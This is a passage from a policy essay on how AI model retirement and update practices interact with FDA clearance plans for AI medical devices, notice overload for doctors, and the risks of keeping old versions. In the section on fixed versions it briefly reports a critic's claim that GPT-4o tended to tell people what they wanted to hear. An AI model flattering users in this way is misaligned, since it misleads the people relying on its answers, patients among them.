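These plans work best when the maker controls the model. The maker has to describe changes in advance, though the 2024 text also covers devices that update themselves. Goryachev (2026), in *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance*, therefore goes too far in writing that the plans assume a model's behaviour is fixed at clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* states that the FDA doesn't appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026, the agency asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices.

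Innolitics found that the usual FDA review took a median of 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so a company that built a medical device on one could lose it months before it had permission to use the replacement, unless it had a plan that covered the change. OpenAI's six months' notice would leave about two weeks to spare. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates would help, because the company could start preparing a year ahead.

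### Would more disclosure overload users?

A doctor who uses 20 AI tools, each updated quarterly, would receive 80 notices a year. If eight of them affected her patients, she would have to read all 80 to find those eight, and would probably stop reading.

This is a good reason not to send every notice to every user, but the notices are still worth writing. Someone at the hospital could read all 80 and pass on the eight that matter, though that person would have to know how doctors use each tool, and a doctor's private rule about elderly patients may not appear in any document. A detailed record would also help an investigator find out what changed before a misdiagnosis, even if nobody had read it until then.

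### Do fixed versions keep old faults?

Pinning can also keep people on a version they would be better off without. A hospital that keeps its old model for six months after a more accurate one is ready may be protecting its doctors' habits and harming its patients. Users' attachment to a version doesn't prove it is good for them. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o was especially prone to telling people what they wanted to hear, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem.

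Providers can treat dangerous faults differently from ordinary improvements. OpenAI's notice periods, for instance, don't apply when safety requires withdrawing a model sooner. For ordinary improvements, providers can keep both versions available for a time so that users can compare them before having to switch.

The FDA's plans partly address the same objection, since they let makers release planned improvements without waiting months for a new review. Users can get to know a device without a plan more easily because it changes less often, but they may have to live with a known weakness for longer.
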